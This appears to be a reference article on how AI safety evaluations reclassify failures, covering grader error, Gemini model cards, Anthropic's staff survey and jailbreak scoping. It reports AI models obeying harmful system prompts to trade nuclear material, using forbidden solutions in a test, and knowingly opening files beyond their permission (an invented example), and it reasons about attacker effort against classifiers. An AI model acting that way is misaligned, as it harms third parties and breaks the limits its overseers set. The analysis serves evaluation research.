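# How AI safety evaluations reclassify failures as out of scope

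## What a safety evaluation reports and what counts as a failure

An AI safety evaluation tests whether a model does something that its developer or an outside tester has decided it must not do, such as helping someone make a weapon or breaking into a computer it was told to leave alone. Testers run the model many times, label each run a pass or a failure, and report the share that failed. Developers publish these figures when they release a model, and customers, researchers and governments use them to judge how far to trust it.

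Testers sometimes relabel failures after seeing the results. The reason may be that a grading program misread an answer, that an attacker tricked the model into the bad behaviour, that the test was too artificial to reveal much about ordinary use, or that the developer's safety policy never covered the event. Any of these can be a sound reason to set a failure aside. But doing so lowers the published failure rate without changing the model, and a reader who sees only the lower figure cannot tell whether the reason was sound.

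### From a set of prompts to a percentage

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines most of the basic terms. A *task* is a single test with fixed inputs and success criteria. A *trial*, or run, is one attempt at a task. Testers usually run several trials because a model's output varies between attempts. The *transcript* is the complete record of a run, including the model's reasoning and tool use. The *outcome* is the state of the environment at the end of the run, which may not match what the model wrote. For example, a model can report that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. A *grader* assigns the score. It can be a person, code that looks for an exact string, or a second language model following a written scoring guide (a rubric).

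The failure rate published for a safety evaluation is the number of runs labelled as failures divided by the number of runs counted. In a hypothetical test, a model works as an office assistant with permission to use one folder, and any run in which it opens a file outside that folder is a failure. If the grader finds 20 such runs in 200, the failure rate is 10%.

A failure in this sense is a result that breaks the rule the evaluation checks, whether or not anyone would have come to harm. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), which tested three small models, warns against reading a low score as a guarantee of safety or a high score as evidence of actual harm.

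The grader is the part of the fraction that gives most trouble. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, analyse the attack success rate, which is the failure rate of a test in which someone is trying to make the model misbehave. They separate the verdict that a perfectly informed expert would reach from the verdict of the actual grader. If α is the true failure rate, then on average

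measured rate = (share of real failures the grader catches) × α + (share of safe answers it wrongly flags) × (1 − α).

In their example, two systems each fail half the time and the grader is right about 80% of the answers from each, yet the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if, for instance, the grader catches 90% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its safe answers, but catches 76% of the second system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its safe answers. The grader is equally accurate on both systems, but its mistakes are more often false alarms on the first and missed failures on the second. *SoK* (2025), a review of 272 studies of prompt security, had automated graders judge identical outputs again and found that the success rate also depended on how the forbidden behaviour was described to the grader.

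Evaluators must also decide how many tries count as one result. If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer on each try, 392 tries will produce at least one about 98% of the time. An earlier study found that 31% of its 160 prompts succeeded on a single try against Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 answers to each prompt, at a setting that makes output more random, and counted the prompt as a success if any answer qualified. Their success rate was 83%. They used a different grader, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but most of the gap probably comes from how they counted successes.

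Careful testers add a margin of error. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry ministry, gives the example of a model that succeeds on 83 out of 100 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%. The model's failure rate is therefore 17%, with an interval from 11% to 26%. That interval accounts for chance in the choice of questions, but not for a tester's decision about what to count. If a reviewer sets aside five of the 17 failures, the interval shifts down with the failure rate and looks about as precise as before.

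### Who writes the documents around the number

Developers report these results in a *system card* or *model card*, usually on the day of release. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google among the companies that publish them, and treats Microsoft's "Transparency Notes" as an equivalent. A California statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces as *California § 22757.12*, now requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a transparency report at or before release, and accepts a system card in its place. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. The statute does not require developers to report how many runs they left out of a count.

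Much of the material in a system card comes from *red teaming*, in which people try to make a system behave harmfully. Red teamers spend much of their time looking for *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. They may be the developer's own staff, contractors, or a government body. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), OpenAI has used outside red teamers since it released the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022.

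A *threat model* describes who or what could cause harm, how, and which cases a safeguard or test is meant to cover. Developers write one for their safeguards, and benchmark designers write one for their benchmark (a standard test that anyone can run on different models). Chouldechova and colleagues want it to have three parts: exact criteria for a successful attack, the range of harmful goals the prompts are drawn from, and the conditions under which the attacker works. If any part is vague, people can later dispute whether a given failure counts.

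The *safety framework* is the developer's published policy tying levels of model capability to required safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, describes these policies as usually made up of if-then commitments, in which the company promises to take certain precautions if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the non-profit evaluator METR, covers twelve developers that have published a framework. In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, according to Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026). Frameworks can also govern what a system card contains. OpenAI's framework, in a passage reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits the company to publish the scope of its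 testing and its reasons for release, though it may redact or summarise.

These documents vary considerably in how much information they give. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 0 (no information) to 2 (thorough). The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 0.56 for the assumptions they made, and 0.15 for how the organisation chose and paid them. The sample ends in February 2025, before California legislated, and later reports may be more thorough.

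### Changing the count once the result is known

After-the-fact reclassification is a change in how a result is counted, made after the result is known. The publication date doesn't matter, so the term includes a change that a tester makes an hour after the run and months before the system card is published. It also includes changes that turn a pass into a failure. The term does not imply that the change was right or wrong.

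Reclassification takes five forms. The examples below come from the invented office test, and the last column shows the result if the change applies to six of the 20 failures.

| Form | Invented example | Effect on the 10% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling a failure as a pass | A reviewer decides that the model saw a payroll file's name but never opened the file. | 14 of 200, or 7.0% |
| Dropping the run from the count | The server crashed halfway, so the tester leaves the run out. | 14 of 194, or 7.2% |
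| Lowering its severity | The model copied nothing from the payroll file, so "serious" becomes "minor". | Still 10%, with six fewer serious failures |
| Attributing it to another cause | The user had asked for a colleague's salary, so the developer records misuse, not misalignment. | Still 10%, with six fewer failures put down to the model |
| Changing the rule it broke | "Must not open other files" becomes "must not alter other files". | Unknown until someone rescores all 200 runs |

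*Misuse* here means harm attributed to a person who deliberately uses the model to cause it, and *misalignment* means harm attributed to the model acting against its developer's intentions. A change in a failure's recorded cause or severity is easy to overlook because the headline failure rate stays the same. It can still matter more than a change in the rate, since a developer may delay a release over six cases of misalignment but adjust a filter over six cases of misuse.

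Reclassifying a failure is different from concealing it or never running the test. A developer can reclassify a failure openly and explain why, whereas concealment leaves readers unaware of the result or misinformed about it. California law also treats the two differently, forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempting statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Omitting a test may be worse for safety than any relabelling, but it produces no result to reclassify.

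A scope limit declared in advance is different, because whoever sets it does not know which results it will remove. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) assumes an attacker who can send one prompt and read one response, and it excludes attacks spread over several turns. This limit applies equally to every model, though it may be too narrow, since real attackers can continue the conversation. Legislators can also set such limits. California requires developers to report cases in which a model deceptively subverts their controls, but Kodama and Chen point out that this requirement does not cover behaviour in tests designed to elicit deception.

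Correcting a real error is harder to distinguish from reclassification, because a correction usually comes after the result and takes one of the five forms. The difference is that the original rule, properly applied, already gave the new label. In an example from Anthropic's guide, the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher then found faults including a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score was 95% after repairs, but the team had also given the model a less restrictive software setup, so grading errors do not explain the whole rise. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reads transcripts as well as counting passes, partly because bugs can make a model look less capable than it is.

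In a similar-looking case from the same guide, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy during a flight-booking task and got the customer a better result than the task's designers had foreseen. The grader marked the run as a failure, but this time it had correctly applied the rule it was given. Counting the run as a pass would change that rule, perhaps for good reason, and the change would need its own justification.

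### Four checks

Evaluators have no settled procedure for deciding when a reclassification is sound. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as only beginning to emerge. The four checks below are this reference's own, not a published standard, though each has precedents.

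One question is whether the rule for setting results aside was written before anyone saw the results. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats preregistration (fixing the plan before collecting data) as best practice. The network joins government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance deals mainly with capability tests and leaves red teaming aside, so applying it to safety tests is a reasonable extension that the network has not endorsed.

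Another check is whether the rule applies to passes as well as failures. The network asks evaluators to judge all outputs using the same criteria, rubrics and graders. A reviewer who looks for mistakes only among the failures will find only mistakes that make the model look worse than it is.

The report must also disclose how many cases were removed, why they were removed, and the failure rate with and without them. Chouldechova and colleagues found that errors in attack success rates often can't be corrected later unless the testers kept very detailed logs.

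Finally, an outsider should be able to apply the rule and reach the same answer. Under a similar standard in Anthropic's guide, a task is good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict. The outsider need not be a member of the public. ISED advises evaluators to leave working jailbreaks out of public reports and share them, where necessary, with trusted parties such as government institutes.

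In an invented transcript from the office test, the model has to total the March invoices, but a faulty setup script has left its folder empty. It searches the drive and finds the invoices in a neighbouring folder. It notes in its reasoning that it has no permission to use that folder, but opens the files anyway and finishes the job. The grader records a failure, but the tester later drops the run because the setup was broken.

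Suppose the tester's plan, dated before the first run, excluded every run with a missing-file error in its setup log. The tester searches all 200 logs and finds nine such runs, three failures and six passes. The system card gives the failure rate with those runs, 20 of 200 (10%), and without them, 17 of 191 (8.9%), and includes the nine transcripts. Anyone with the logs can repeat the search. This exclusion meets all four checks.

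At another company, nobody wrote such a plan. A reviewer reads the 20 failing transcripts, notices the empty folder in three of them, drops those three and publishes 17 of 197 (8.6%) with a remark about "environment issues". The model's behavior and the fault in the setup are the same as before, but the exclusion fails every check: no rule existed beforehand, six passes with the same fault stayed in the count, the reader cannot see what was removed, and "environment issues" is too vague for an outsider to apply. The two published rates differ by only 0.3 percentage points, so nobody would suspect a problem from the rate alone.

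The checks test the procedure, not whether the rule is wise. A critic could fairly object to the careful company's exclusion too, because files go missing in real offices and the model knowingly crossed a limit when they did. That company published the transcripts, so the critic can use them to argue the point. A late rule should not always be rejected, either. If nobody had foreseen the faulty script, a tester who then searched all 200 logs and published both rates would fail only the check on timing. Refusing the correction would mean publishing a figure the tester knew was distorted.

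## Rechecking only the bad results

The simplest reason for setting a failure aside is that the grader flagged an answer that broke no rule, which is called a *false positive*. A reviewer may also find that the answer broke the rule only mildly. Either finding can be correct. But a grader that flags harmless answers usually misses some harmful ones too, and a reviewer who rechecks only the flagged answers won't find them.

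### The "non-egregious" label on Gemini model cards

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses automated graders to check whether its Gemini models break the company's content policies, which cover things such as hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous instructions. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports the results as percentage-point changes from the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro. The change was +0.10 for text prompts, +0.11 for prompts in several languages and −0.33 for prompts containing images. The card labels the text and multilingual figures "non-egregious".

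Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) explains that an increase on the safety tests means more violations. The company prints improvements in green and regressions in red. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore did slightly worse than its predecessor on text and multilingual prompts, and slightly better on images. Gemini 3.1 Pro's model card says that the model "outperforms Gemini 3.0 Pro across both safety and tone", which is true for safety only if the gain on images outweighs the two losses.

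Changes this small may well be due to chance. If about 3% of answers break a policy, a tester would need more than 200,000 answers from each model to get the 95% margin of error on the difference down to 0.1 percentage points. Google does not publish the number of answers it tested.

The regressions in 2025 were much larger. In the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, released that April, violations rose by 4.1 points on text prompts and 9.6 points on image prompts compared with Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the general release version, they rose by 8.7 and 12.9 points. A few hundred answers from each model would be enough to distinguish changes of that size from chance, yet all four figures have the same "non-egregious" label as the tiny changes in 2026.

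The table below shows these results alongside those in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026). A dagger stands for the label "non-egregious".

| Model and comparison | Text | Multilingual | Images | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Flash preview against 2.0 Flash | +4.1† | −0.49 | +9.6† | no figure |
| 2.5 Flash general release against 2.0 Flash | +8.7† | +1.55 | +12.9† | no figure |
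| 3 Pro against 2.5 Pro | −10.4 | +0.2† | +3.1† | +3.7† |
| 3.1 Pro against 3 Pro | +0.10† | +0.11† | −0.33 | −0.08 |
| 3.5 Flash against 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 | +0.8† |

Violations rose in nine of these safety results, and Google labelled eight of the rises. It made no comparable comment on any of the falls, including the 10.4-point fall for Gemini 3 Pro. That fall may be entirely real, or it may be partly due to the grader missing more of the new model's failures. A reviewer could find out only by reading answers that the grader had passed.

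The label rests on a manual review. Google DeepMind says it expects its automated results to vary, so staff read flagged content to look for "egregious or dangerous material". They found that losses were "overwhelmingly either a) false positives or b) not egregious". This wording combines two different findings. It would be true if 95 of 100 flagged answers were false positives and five were mild violations, or if the numbers were reversed. In the first case, the grader was poor and the model was close to faultless. In the second, the grader was good and the model broke the company's policy 95 times. The wording would also be true if a few answers were egregious violations, which readers would most want to know about. Google gives no counts for any of these groups.

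It also does not define "egregious". It applies the label to two increases in unjustified refusals, where the model turned down requests it could safely have answered. Such refusals contain no dangerous material, so the label must mean something different there, perhaps only that the increase was small.

In 2025 Google DeepMind was more specific. It wrote that the losses of Gemini 2.5 Flash clustered around explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, mostly in creative work such as historical fiction. It also said it had trained the model to follow instructions more closely and to answer prompts that older models may have wrongly refused. This account is detailed enough for readers to dispute. The change might matter much less to someone who runs a writing tool for adults than to someone who runs a homework app.

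Later cards keep the review's verdict but omit the description. The same sentence about losses appears, word for word, in the cards for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash, and in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* and *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*. The company last updated the 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite cards in July 2026, according to its *Model cards* index. Readers learn little from the sentence about any particular model, since it appears even in the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, where no safety result got worse. The review may still have taken place each time, because a company that follows the same procedure may reasonably describe it in the same words. But Google DeepMind has plainly reused some text between cards. A footnote in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card still names Gemini 2.5 Pro as the comparison for tone, although the table compares the model with Gemini 3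 Pro.

To Google's credit, the published changes come from the automated graders, so the company has apparently not subtracted the false positives that its reviewers found. It plays down the regression with a label but still publishes the raw figure, which is much better than publishing only a corrected one. Other tests also point towards the reassuring reading, though Google gives no figures for them either. Evaluators outside the development team, using prompts hidden from the model's developers, found Gemini 2.5 Flash about as safe as Gemini 2.0 Flash, and specialist red teams reached a similar verdict on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

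Google also warns in the cards that it has improved its evaluations, so the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. The warning is appropriate, and better graders are useful. But the cards give only changes, never the underlying rates, so readers cannot add up the changes across generations to learn whether the models break policy more or less often than they did in 2025.

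### What one-sided review does to a failure rate

In a hypothetical test, a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 30 are harmful. The grader catches 80% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of the other 970. A reviewer then reads every flagged answer and clears all the false positives and nothing else.

| Stage | Harmful answers counted | Harmless answers counted | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
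| Grader alone | 24 | about 19 | 4.3% |
| After review of flagged answers | 24 | 0 | 2.4% |
| Truth | 30 | 0 | 3.0% |

The reviewer never sees the six harmful answers that the grader missed. In the formula given earlier for a grader's measured rate (here the raw rate), let *s* be the share of harmful answers the grader catches and *f* the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags. One-sided review removes the false alarms and leaves only the first term:

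rate after one-sided review = *s*α, where α is the true failure rate.

Since *s* is less than 1 for any grader that misses something, the reviewed rate is always too low, however carefully the reviewer reads.

A reviewed rate that is too low can still be more accurate than the raw rate. In this example, 2.4% is closer to the truth than 4.3%. But that depends on how often the grader wrongly flags harmless answers. If it wrongly flagged 0.6% of them instead of 2%, its false alarms and misses would almost exactly cancel, the raw rate would be about 3.0%, and the review would replace a correct figure with one that is too low. The reviewed rate is more accurate only when the grader wrongly flags more than about 1.2% of harmless answers.

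Rechecking only the bad results distorts comparisons between models even more. Suppose the developer published a raw failure rate of 4.3% for last year's model and publishes a reviewed rate of 2.4% for this year's. The failure rate seems to have dropped by about 45%, even if the two models behave identically.

Reviewing the flagged answers of both models fixes the comparison only if the grader catches the same share of harmful answers from each. In that case, both reviewed rates are 2.4%, which correctly shows no change. But if the new model words its harmful answers in a less familiar way and the grader catches only 60% of them, its reviewed rate falls to 1.8%. It then appears a quarter safer than the old model, even though the reviewer treated both alike.

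Google's tables avoid the crude version of this error, because they compare automated results with automated results. There is still a problem with using false positives to explain away a regression. If the grader is equally accurate on both models, its false alarms inflate both rates, and most of the inflation disappears when one rate is subtracted from the other. What remains is

change in raw rate = (*s* − *f*) × change in true rate.

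With the invented grader, a measured rise of 4.1 points would mean a true rise of about 5.3 points, so the regression would be worse than it looked even if half the flagged answers were false positives. False positives could account for the whole 4.1 points only if the grader made more of them on the new model, wrongly flagging about 6% of its harmless answers instead of 2%. That could happen, because Google had trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer touchy requests instead of refusing them, which gives the grader more text to misread. To find out whether it did, reviewers would have to read the old model's flagged answers too.

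"Losses" may mean only the prompts on which the new model failed and the old one passed. Reviewing only those prompts also favors the new model, because some of its wins will be prompts on which the grader wrongly flagged the old model, and nobody has reviewed those.

### The staff survey behind Claude Opus 4.6's rating

People's opinions can be rechecked in the same way as a grader's verdicts. Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. If a model crosses it, Anthropic must make a detailed case that it has dealt with the risks of the model pursuing goals of its own. By early 2026 the company's newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had passed most of the automated tests used to rule out that level of ability, so the tests could no longer settle whether it was below the threshold. According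 to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

Survey respondents judged whether improvements to the software and tools around the model had a greater than 50% chance of making it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought that outcome unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Five of the 16 answers, or 31%, were therefore worrying.

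Anthropic then contacted all five. Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with their view, such as doubting that the model could manage week-long tasks even with human help. The company reports that each person either had been forecasting an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The final count was 0 of 16.

Anthropic does not report following up with any of the eleven. A misread question can produce a reassuring answer as easily as a worrying one, and some of the eleven may also have given inconsistent answers. Estimates of how much the model raised people's productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, and several respondents thought it had enough "raw power" for entry-level research but lacked context and tools. It would have been just as reasonable to question someone who answered "unlikely" while reporting a very large gain.

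Anthropic's February 2026 risk report stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold as defined. But Anthropic privately told METR, an evaluator that reviewed the report, that one of the five had never directly given the reassuring answer and "was clearly answering something different". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) proposes a more accurate description: one participant did not directly answer the question, and the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after follow-up. Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one, which METR (2026) treats as a significant issue in the summary of its original review.

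METR was less critical of the follow-up itself. It thought employees might feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in a conversation than in a survey, but classed this as a minor issue. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

METR was more troubled by the choice of answers. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 49% and one who put it at 1% would have ticked the same box. Sixteen such answers cannot show that the risk is very low. The framing also favored low answers, because the survey's key table asked about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. The question specified "modest" improvements to the surrounding software, a word missing from the risk report. Ruling out replacement after modest improvements is a weaker claim than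 ruling it out after any improvements. The sample was also small. Even if 0 of 16 were a clean result from a random sample of staff, it would be compatible with as many as 17% of staff believing that the model met the threshold.

The survey may have given the right answer, but it was poor evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the line. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low, but it based that view on other evidence, including its own tests and the model's months in public use without credible reports that it had automated a scientific field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the risk report alone.

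### The case for bias, premise by premise

The Gemini cards and the survey suggest a general argument, which can be set out as follows.

Premise 1: The people who classify failures have room for judgement.

Premise 2: They, or their employers, gain when there are fewer failures.

Premise 3: They recheck only the results that look bad.

Premise 4: Readers cannot recover the original counts.

Conclusion: Published results will tend to make models look safer than they are, and readers will be unable to correct for it.

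In the worked example, even a reviewer with no discretion and nothing to gain would arrive at 2.4% when the true figure was 3.0%, so the argument doesn't require bad faith or, strictly, the first two premises. Judgement and incentives matter because they can lower the figure further by turning doubtful failures into cleared ones.

Premise 1 is fairly weak for false positives, because graders make mistakes. The grader described earlier, for example, was wrong to reject "96.12". When the rule is clear, a reviewer who overrules such a mistake is applying the rule, not exercising discretion. The premise is strong for severity. Two sensible people can agree that a story breaks a policy on hateful content but disagree about whether it is egregious, and without a published definition neither can show that the other is wrong. The premise is also strong for the survey, because deciding that a colleague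 was really answering a different question is a judgement, even if it is a correct one.

Developers benefit from low numbers, but they also need accurate ones to find out what to fix, and a failure that a reviewer excuses may later embarrass them publicly. Their conduct is also mixed. Google published a 12.9-point regression that it could have left out. Anthropic called its case for Claude Opus 4.6 "more tenuous than for any previous model." It judged the model to be below the threshold but still published the kind of risk report that crossing it would have required. It also held a veto over METR's review and let the criticism appear.

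These are good reasons to reject the idea that a company manipulates every figure, but the premise requires only a slight bias in unclear cases. A reviewer who sincerely believes that a model is safe will look harder for reasons to excuse a failure than for reasons to question a pass. Google DeepMind says that its human red teamers work outside the model's development team, but doesn't specify who manually reviews flagged answers. Reviewers would have less opportunity for bias if they didn't know which model had written each answer.

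The main defence against Premise 3 is that rechecking passed answers takes much more time. In the worked example, the grader flagged 43 answers and passed 957, and only six of the 957 are harmful. A random sample of 200 passed answers would include none of the six about a quarter of the time. A team with a release date has good reason to concentrate on the flagged answers, particularly if it wants to catch something dangerous before release. Google describes refining its graders to reduce false negatives as well as false positives, so it evidently does not ignore missed failures.

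These reasons justify the review, but using it to discount a failure rate requires evidence from both sides. Gathering that evidence can also be made less work. For its tests of autonomous research, Anthropic tried having a Claude model compare results across all the evaluations, not just the suspicious ones. The analysis found grading failures, and it found that Claude Opus 4.6 had used forbidden solutions in parts of one programming test, which would make the model look more capable than it was. It also found that the model sometimes kept editing a working solution until it introduced bugs, which would make it look less capable. A reviewer looking for errors in only one direction could easily have missed one of these problems. A model may share blind spots with a related model it is checking, so this is not a full substitute for human readers, but it makes reviewing the passes much less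 work. In the survey, the extra work hardly justifies leaving the other side unchecked, since it would have involved only eleven more messages.

Premise 4 is only partly true of these cases. The Gemini cards show the raw changes, and Anthropic's system card gives the original split of 11, three and two and describes the follow-up. Developers have a sound reason to keep test prompts private, because a prompt that reliably produces harmful answers is useful to an attacker, and a published prompt may end up in the next model's training data. But they could still publish how many answers they tested, how many the grader flagged, how many flagged answers reviewers cleared or downgraded, how many passing answers reviewers checked, and how many of those passes they overturned. These figures would not help attackers and would take almost no effort to report once the review is over.

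Outsiders can test a public model, but without the original prompts they can't tell whether a particular reclassification was right. Private access can provide the missing information. METR learned of the missing survey answer because Anthropic gave it details of the follow-up in correspondence. Someone with only the risk report would have read that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, and could not have discovered that one of them had never quite said so.

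## Failures attributed to jailbreaks and misuse

A reviewer can agree that a model did something harmful and still attribute the failure to the user. Developers usually do this by saying that the user jailbroke or misused the model.

Jailbreaks and misuse often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A researcher who gets a model to write malicious code, reports the method to the developer and deletes the code has jailbroken the model without misusing it. If a fraudster gets a forged invoice just by asking for one, that is misuse without a jailbreak. Both labels shift responsibility to the attacker. Calling a failure a jailbreak attributes it to the attacker's skill, because the term implies that the model would have behaved well if nobody had tricked it. Calling it misuse attributes it to the attacker's aims, even if the safeguards did nothing to stop the request.

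Calling a failure a jailbreak or misuse can be accurate and still leave the developer to explain why its safeguard failed. The harm needed both a user who wanted it and a safeguard that let the request through. Developers build safeguards because they expect some users to want harmful things, so it would be odd to excuse a safeguard for failing to stop one of them. The cause is still worth recording because it affects the remedy. A developer can close the account of a fraudster who asks for forged invoices, but it would have to retrain a model that forged them for customers who had asked for genuine ones.

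### When the system prompt asks for harm

Misuse is hardest to distinguish from misalignment when the harmful instruction is in the *system prompt*, which the company running an application writes and the model reads before any user message. A bank might use it to tell a model to discuss only mortgages. Developers train models to give the system prompt considerable weight because businesses could not otherwise build products on them.

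Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports that early versions of Claude Opus 4 often complied when testers put harmful instructions in the system prompt. In simulated settings, they tried to trade stolen identities and nuclear material on black markets and, with some hesitation, helped plan attacks on infrastructure. Late in training, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out a set of training examples meant to teach the model to refuse in such cases. It added them and reported that the behaviour became much rarer but did not disappear.

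This could be called misuse because the model did what it was told and had not come up with the idea of selling nuclear material itself. A model that does harm only on request poses a different danger from one that does harm unasked. It could also be called misalignment because Anthropic had intended the model to refuse. The missing training examples strengthen the case for misalignment, because both the cause and the remedy lay with the developer.

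The behaviour is both misuse and misalignment under the definitions used so far, because misuse depends on what the user wanted and misalignment on what the developer wanted. It would be only misuse if the developer had meant the model to obey any instruction, and only misalignment if nobody had asked for the harm. A results table that allows only one cause per failure therefore forces the reviewer to omit one when both apply.

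Anthropic reported the behaviour in the card's alignment section. It acknowledged that the model was in a sense only following instructions, but judged the behaviour misaligned by its own standards. Anthropic could easily have defended classifying it as misuse, which would have been less embarrassing.

Anthropic has counted cooperation with misuse in different ways. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it showed a single "concerning behavior" score covering both cooperation with human misuse and bad actions the model took on its own initiative. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has separate scores for helping a harmful user, obeying a harmful system prompt, and taking misaligned actions that nobody requested. Separate scores are more informative if readers see all of them. If a model obeyed harmful instructions in 12 of 1,000 test conversations and did harm unasked in three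 others, the developer could truthfully advertise a misalignment rate of 0.3%, while the combined rate would be 1.5%.

### Why a safeguard might ignore narrow jailbreaks

A *universal jailbreak* is a single technique that gets past a model's safeguards across most of a harmful domain, such as biological weapons or hacking. A *narrow jailbreak* works only for a particular request or a small group of them. Developers worry much more about universal jailbreaks and may leave narrow ones out of a safeguard's scope.

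Anthropic excluded some jailbreaks from the scope of its protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter standard called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). The protections for public use focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote that they are not intended to prevent non-universal jailbreaks, or to stop people from extracting single, commonly available facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. The standard also covers theft of the model, but limits which kinds of thieves the company must keep out.

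Anthropic was concerned about a model assisting with "extended, end-to-end" weapons work beyond what people can already do without one. Someone with only basic training would need many answers over weeks, each depending on the last, and help whenever a step went wrong. A jailbreak that produces one forbidden answer leaves nearly all of that work undone, whereas a universal jailbreak gives the builder help almost whenever they need it.

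A simple model makes the argument easier to examine. Suppose a project needs *n* answers that the safeguards block. It takes *c* hours to find a narrow jailbreak for each answer, and *U* hours to find a universal jailbreak that unlocks them all. A sensible attacker takes the cheaper route, so

attacker's effort = the smaller of *U* and *n* × *c*.

An attacker who needs 200 answers and spends three hours on a narrow jailbreak for each will take 600 hours. If a universal jailbreak takes 100 hours to find, the attacker will look for one instead. The developer then gains nothing by making narrow jailbreaks twice as hard, and benefits only from raising *U*, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak. Using narrow jailbreaks also gives the developer more chances to notice the attacker. If monitoring has an independent 2% chance of catching each attempt, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has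 about a 98% chance of being caught at least once.

The reasoning is weak when an attacker needs only a few answers. By the same formula, the attacker's effort is three hours when *n* is 1, however hard it is to find a universal jailbreak. A trained biologist may be missing only one or two steps, and in other domains a single answer may be enough to do damage.

Narrow jailbreaks may also become faster to find with practice. Attackers share what works, and a trick that gets one question answered may need only small changes to work on the next. If the average time drops from three hours to 20 minutes, 200 answers take about 67 hours, and collecting narrow jailbreaks becomes quicker than finding a universal one. A developer who dismissed each narrow jailbreak as out of scope would miss their combined effect.

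There is also no agreed line between universal and non-universal jailbreaks. Anthropic describes universal jailbreaks as systematic attacks that "consistently extract long chains" of useful information, but it is unclear whether a technique that works on 40% of the relevant questions would qualify, or how to classify two techniques that each work on a different half. A developer who learns of such a case after release has considerable freedom to call it non-universal.

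Anthropic announced that its protections were not meant to stop narrow jailbreaks when it activated them, before the public had attacked the released model. If somebody later reports a narrow jailbreak for a biology question, the company can say that it never promised to stop it, and anyone can confirm this. But that is no reason to omit the answer from a count of harmful answers.

### The Fable 5 dispute

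Anthropic's two most capable models went offline in June 2026 for almost three weeks because of a disagreement about how serious one jailbreak was. The company had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive security work. It released Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking tasks.

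The most important of these safeguards are *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the ones that look harmful. Anthropic sets them to also block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this extra blocking the "safety margin" and made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite the classifiers. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios'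 *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

At about 1 p.m. on June 12, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m., a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring Anthropic to get a government licence before letting any foreign national anywhere use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

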